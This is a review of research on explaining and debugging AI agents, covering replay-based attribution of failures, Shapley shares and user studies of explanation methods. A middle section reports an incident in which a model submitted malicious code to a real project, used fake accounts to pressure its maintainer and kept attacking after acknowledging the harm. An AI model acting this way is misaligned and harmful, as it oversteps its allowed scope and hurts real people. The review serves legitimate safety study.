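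Suppose the support agent approves the refund in 60% of fresh attempts at the decision, and that it always calls the tool after approving.

| Step that the model chooses again | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

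The lookup seems as important as the decision only because the agent has to decide again after every new lookup. CausalFlow's rule could lead to the same mistake, since there is a 78% chance that at least one of three harmless rewordings of the lookup would prevent the refund. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here, that is the decision, because redoing any later step no longer prevents the refund.

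The selected step can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent abandons the refund at the tool call 5% of the time. There is a 60% chance that ten reruns from there would all end in a refund, in which case the rule would select the decision. A thousand reruns would almost certainly reveal the 5-point effect, and the rule would select the tool call, even though the decision had a much larger effect. An investigator should therefore look at the sizes of the effects as well as the selected step.

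Like CARL's measure of critical states, resampling can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes. If the agent obeyed the planted instruction every time, resampling would show no effect at any step. Causal Agent Replay has four other interventions that can help: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier text, and switching to a different model from that step onwards. For example, deleting the planted instruction from the customer's message would reveal its influence.

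The Who and When labels mark where an error began, which can be earlier than the point of commitment. Suppose a programming agent misreads a file at step 3 but would notice the mistake at step 8 in half of all reruns. In a run where it doesn't notice, the annotators would choose step 3, and Shah's rule would choose step 8, the last good chance to recover. A developer might want to fix either step, so a low score on the benchmark wouldn't show that the rule was wrong.

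### When two steps fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if the agent makes the wrong choice at both of two steps, as it did in the recorded run, and that it makes each wrong choice 30% of the time. If the agent chooses again at the first step, it must also choose again at the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, an effect of 91 points. If it chooses again only at the second step, the rate falls to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, so they can't be shares of responsibility for the failure, which could total at most 100.

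Shah divides the effect with the Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide an effect between agents. The method holds some steps at their recorded actions and resamples the others:

| Steps held as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| One of the two | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Holding a step adds 21 points if the other is free to change and 70 points if the other is also held. Each step's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points, and the shares add up to the total effect of 91. In a simulated run of this kind with a third, irrelevant step, Causal Agent Replay estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

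The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so the method samples them at random and reports a confidence interval for each share. Long runs would still require a lot of computation.

Shah tested Causal Agent Replay only on simulated runs with planted causes. This is a useful check that many other methods lack, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real failures. The demonstrations also used imitation tools, because a real refund or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. Liu and Li point out that the text of a run often isn't enough to restore the environment, which may have hidden state or depend on outside services that have since changed.

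The model is also hard to replay exactly. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. The effects it estimates are averages over fresh reruns rather than counterfactuals with chance held fixed.

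### Comparing edited and unedited replays

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that CausalFlow lacks. It studies conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, and tests whether the model's own earlier replies harm its final answer. The method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of these replies with "Acknowledged", replays the recorded user messages, and regenerates all the model's later replies.

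They applied it to 237 conversations with five models. In all of these, the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Editing a reply improved the final score at 31.5% of the positions, left it unchanged at 57.6% and lowered it at 10.8%. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the score. Among the 157 with a pass or fail result, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned a failure into a success.

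The last two percentages use the same "any of several" rule as CausalFlow. Each conversation had about six edits. If an unedited replay of a failed conversation had a 10% chance of success, six replays would produce at least one success 47% of the time, almost exactly the reported share.

Li and colleagues compared edited with unedited replays in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, to separate the effect of the edits from luck. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the matching unedited replay, 127 gave the same result and 35 gave a worse one. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Earlier replies therefore caused some of the failures. But the comparison establishes an average effect, and a single pair of replays can't show whether a particular reply caused a failure.

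In another check that supports the same conclusion, the researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations, the one an investigator would be most likely to blame, and repeated it twice at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

Li and colleagues also found that the amount of attention Qwen3-14B gave to a reply did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing. SOAP uses attention to estimate which steps depend on which, so this result is a reason to doubt that its weights measure causal influence, even if they help it match the labels.

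Replaying the user's messages is a further limitation. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" might have asked a different question next, so the measured effect leaves out any influence through the user's response.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into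 accepting it.

In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and described them as part of the exercise, which might suggest that it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the information available to the model.

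When a run becomes too long for a model to process, a summary replaces the earlier text. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones, and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that the project had turned up only through a keyword match. Others stated that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

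Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications, chosen at random. Each continuation could last up to 50 turns. Another language model generated realistic tool results, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

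With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and not allowed. But it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 25 runs to 3. But with so few runs, the true rate after the prohibition could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The researchers tested the prohibition only together with the 16 clarifications, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked alone. The two may have worked together, as in the failure that needs two mistakes.

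The experiment shows that a lack of evidence about the maintainer didn't cause the attack, at least from this point in the run. It is weaker evidence about the model's belief, because the researchers changed the facts in the summary and not the reasoning that followed. After the explicit prohibition, Mythos 5 still sometimes described the maintainer as simulated while attacking. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from the assumption it works from during a long task. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, and see whether the attack stops.

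Two other possible causes were the same in every replay. Every summary still contained the model's ranked list of next steps, which included submitting the malicious code. Mythos 5 had also already begun its attack by posting a message designed to trick the maintainer or an AI assistant into running its program. The replays therefore can't show why it first chose this route, or whether it would have continued without the written plan.

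Järviniemi and colleagues found further signs that the stated reasons followed from the attack rather than causing it. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer "simulated". Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than any other model. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file.

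They also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. It answered "simulated" more and more often as the attack went on. In 18 of the runs, another language model judged that the new tool results were evidence *against* a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in six runs and evidence for a link in one. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is indirect, since they had no access to details of the training.

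The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.

The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often treated the environment as simulated. A language model may respond to signs that someone is replaying it, whereas a game-playing agent restarted from a saved state responds only to that state.

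## Whether explanations help people understand and predict agents

A correct explanation doesn't help if people misread it. For example, replays might show that a support agent committed to a refund at its second step, but a developer who misunderstands the result will fix the wrong part of the program. Researchers therefore test explanations on people, and the results depend heavily on what they ask people to do.

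### What the studies measure

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure both what people think of an explanation and what they can do with it, such as finding a fault or working alongside the agent. The table applies the common measures to the robot with the key. The last column gives a way to do well on each measure without understanding the robot.

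| Measure | Question for the participant | How to do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better agent | Which of these two robots would you send? | Reject the one that falls in a clip |
| Predicting the next action | What will it do on the bridge? | Always answer "straight" |
| Knowing when to take over | Would you take control here? | Take control wherever a mistake would be costly |
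| Naming the goal | Is it heading for the door or collecting shiny objects? | Pick the more sensible goal |
| Finding a counterfactual | What change would make it take the key? | Pick what would change your own mind |
| Rating satisfaction or trust | How well do you understand the robot? | Feel confident |

These measures require different knowledge, so an explanation can improve one and not another. Someone who has watched the robot cross the bridge five times can predict its next step there, but may not know whether its goal is to get the key. Some measures also unfairly favour certain explanations. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people can't be tested on predicting an action that the explanation has already told them.

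Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested an explanation of this kind on a different question. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each, picking the agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

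| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influence its choice) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants who read the sentence knew the agent's next action but did little better than chance at identifying its goal. They felt they understood the agent almost as well as with the video. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the sentence, but only about 28% of those answers were right. The reward chart's advantage over chance came mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise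 it by the minus sign.

The video did best, but Towers and colleagues had no comparison group that watched each agent play for the same length of time, so it's unclear from the study whether choosing a similar position from training helped more than ordinary footage would have.

Even two measures from the same task can suggest different conclusions. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played four sessions with an agent that explained itself by audio, by text or not at all. Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per session with audio, 8.0 with text and 4.6 without explanations, but the groups' best scores were about equal. The audio group therefore probably started lower. The explanations may have helped people adapt, or that group may have had more room to improve.

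### Choosing the states and explaining them

Many explanations of a single decision leave open which decision to show. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested the choice of clips separately from the use of saliency maps. They divided 134 people into four groups, who saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps overlaid in green to show what the agent relied on.

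The three Pac-Man agents differed in their training rewards. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants picked the better player in each pair and selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Better agent chosen | Average score for naming objects |
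|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Better clips significantly improved the object scores both without the maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Better clips also helped people choose the better agent, but the effect was significant only without the maps (p = 0.014). The maps produced no significant improvement in either task, and they may have lowered the object scores of people who saw random clips. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement in that group and found p = 0.965, so the corresponding test for harm would have given about 0.035.

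The maps did show some promise when participants described the strategies in their own words. Among participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned the green overlay, and some people in pilot studies misread it. They thought an agent that attended to many places was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned which information mattered.

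Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with reward bars like the ones in the COViz study. To make this breakdown possible, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and chooses actions by their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For the clumsy robot, taking the key is worth +5 from reaching the door and −5 from falling, for a total of 0. Skipping it is worth +4 from the side exit and nothing from falls, for a total of +4. The totals are enough to show that the robot should skip the key, but only the breakdown shows that the risk of falling is the reason. The agent has to learn these separate values during training, so this method can't explain an ordinary agent that has already been trained.

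The researchers again compared four groups, this time with clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by random sampling, which favours frequent situations. They tested 127 people on driving agents and 159 on Pac-Man agents. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. The breakdown significantly improved their answers in both games, however the clips were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS without the breakdown helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the breakdown gave no significant overall benefit in either game.

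Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the breakdown may have helped people identify an agent's preference when two rewards were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its preference for speeding up 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and the breakdown, 44% with the breakdown and clips of frequent states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with clips of frequent states alone. However, the confidence intervals for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

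So the choice of states mattered more than the added explanation in the earlier study, but less in this one. The task accounts for some of that difference. A chart of expected rewards nearly answers the question of which reward an agent prefers, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that it may have suited their task too well. People with the breakdown also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the effect of the breakdown can't be separated from the effect of having a still image to study.

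Participants hardly noticed that the explanations helped them. In the driving study, the breakdown improved their answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found something similar in a 20-person study of summaries describing how a team of agents coordinates. The new summaries helped participants answer questions about the team, but participants showed only a limited preference for them over ordinary policy graphs.

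### Describing an agent by its differences

Most "why" questions imply a comparison, so it seems natural to explain an agent by how it differs from a familiar one. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested one version of this idea. Participants memorised the rule of a player called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of a maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. They then used decision trees to predict what another agent would do.

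A complete tree gave the agent's action in every case. A contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise marked it as the same. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant used both kinds of tree in all four combinations of size.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
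| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

People never did significantly better with the contrastive trees, even when those trees were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the four cases, but it was 92% with a small contrastive tree and 84% with a large complete one, so contrastive trees might still help with much larger policies.

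This result doesn't undermine contrastive "why" questions. The trees described what the agent did differently without explaining why, and participants had only just learned Alice's rule and hadn't expected the agent to follow it. An owner who asks why her robot skipped the key already has the alternative in mind. Amitai and Amir's disagreement clips, which did help people choose between agents, also showed both behaviours on screen, so viewers didn't have to remember one of them.

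### Text written by language models

Fluent text seems to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations of its earlier answers and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, around 15 more correct answers out of 700. The gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and some of it could come from practice. Similarly, people liked the text summaries by Admoni and colleagues more than video clips, but the summaries did not make them significantly better at recognising agents.

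Researchers can use a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information about the case, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this for a model that makes single predictions. Participants judged the size of the model's errors when given a language model's explanation, a placebo explanation written for a different prediction, or no text.

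| Text | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of another prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Explanation of this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Real explanations raised confidence (p = 0.002), while the effect of mismatched explanations, the placebo, fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two. Without the placebo, researchers might have attributed the rise in confidence to the content of the explanations.

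In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received actionable explanations solved puzzles significantly better than those who received placebo explanations. But they were not significantly more satisfied and did not rate the explanations as significantly more informative, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

The most encouraging recent result suggests that explanations can help people find faults. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that sorts a failed run into a known category and presents a flow chart, a written explanation and suggested fixes. In a study of 20 people, half of them technical, participants identified the root cause 89% of the time with this system and 42% with the raw log. They also understood failures 2.8 times as fast. The system outperformed explanations from a general-purpose language model as well.

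This difference is large and useful in practice, but the system names a cause, so people can score well by repeating it. Its classifier is right 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, a confident explanation could send a developer to the wrong part of the program. An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether participants would catch such errors.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

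Researchers can be misled too. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with additional or more direct evidence. The other 43 may be true, but nobody had tested them properly.

The three researchers then tested three plausible claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games that they could alter. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The maps were bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for such gaps. If so, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the area faded when the gap moved left and grew brighter when the gap moved right. Moving the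 ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or changed it at random. The agent's results got worse to varying degrees, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map correctly highlighted something that affected the agent, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or how much the agent depended on it.

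Measurements from 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no consistent relationship between how close enemies were and how bright they were, although close enemies had also seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Saliency maps are persuasive because viewers combine them with the behaviour they see and fill in the meaning themselves. If one robot takes a key to open the door and another takes it because it is shiny, a bright spot on the key would be consistent with either reason. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those by intervention. Their Breakout test measured the map, not where the agent aimed. The agent may still aim for tunnels, but the map isn't good evidence that it does.

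### What a sound test needs

In a fair comparison, every group spends the same time with the agent. Amir and Amir's Pac-Man studies did this fairly well by comparing selected clips with random clips of the same length. In the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues, the groups that could ask questions had more time to think about the agent than the group that only watched video.

A placebo group controls for the effect of receiving any explanation. For the robot, the placebo could be a well-written account of a different robot, with the same length and style as the real explanation. A placebo would have been useful in the StateMask survey, which asked people which explanation matched their intuition, because they might have chosen a placebo that sounded sensible.

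Researchers also need to know the right answer, which is easiest if they plant the fault. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave driving agents a hidden trigger that made them switch behaviour, for instance to trying to hit other cars, and asked participants to find the trigger. *AgentStepper* (2026) used a bug in a coding agent's own program that stopped the agent from applying its changes. For the robot, the fault could be that it takes the key only when the ceiling light is on, and an explanation would pass if people who used it found out that the robot's behaviour depends on the light.

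The wording of the question also affects what a study measures. Participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had to give the agent's next move "according to the explanation". Their answers show whether they understood the explanation. Researchers can tell whether it helped people predict the agent only by comparing those answers with what the agent did next.

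Some of the explanations in a test should be wrong, so that researchers can see whether people notice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides a design for this, although it concerns a classifier rather than an agent. Each group sees heat maps that overlap with the truly important region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then predicts the classifier's answers without feedback.

Study participants should resemble the intended users. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 online participants for failing practice questions, so their results apply to people who are comfortable reading decision trees. Online workers may be suitable for testing explanations meant for the public, but their results are little evidence of how well explanations help engineers with logs to debug. *AgentStepper* came closer to that group by recruiting six computer science students and six PhD candidates.

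Specialists are hard to recruit, though, and studies with few participants can miss large effects. In the study with hidden triggers, eight people used its interactive system and five used HIGHLIGHTS. Even if seven of the eight and only two of the five had found a trigger, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.22). Giving each person many faulty runs, half with the explanation and half with a placebo, would yield much more evidence from the same thirteen people.
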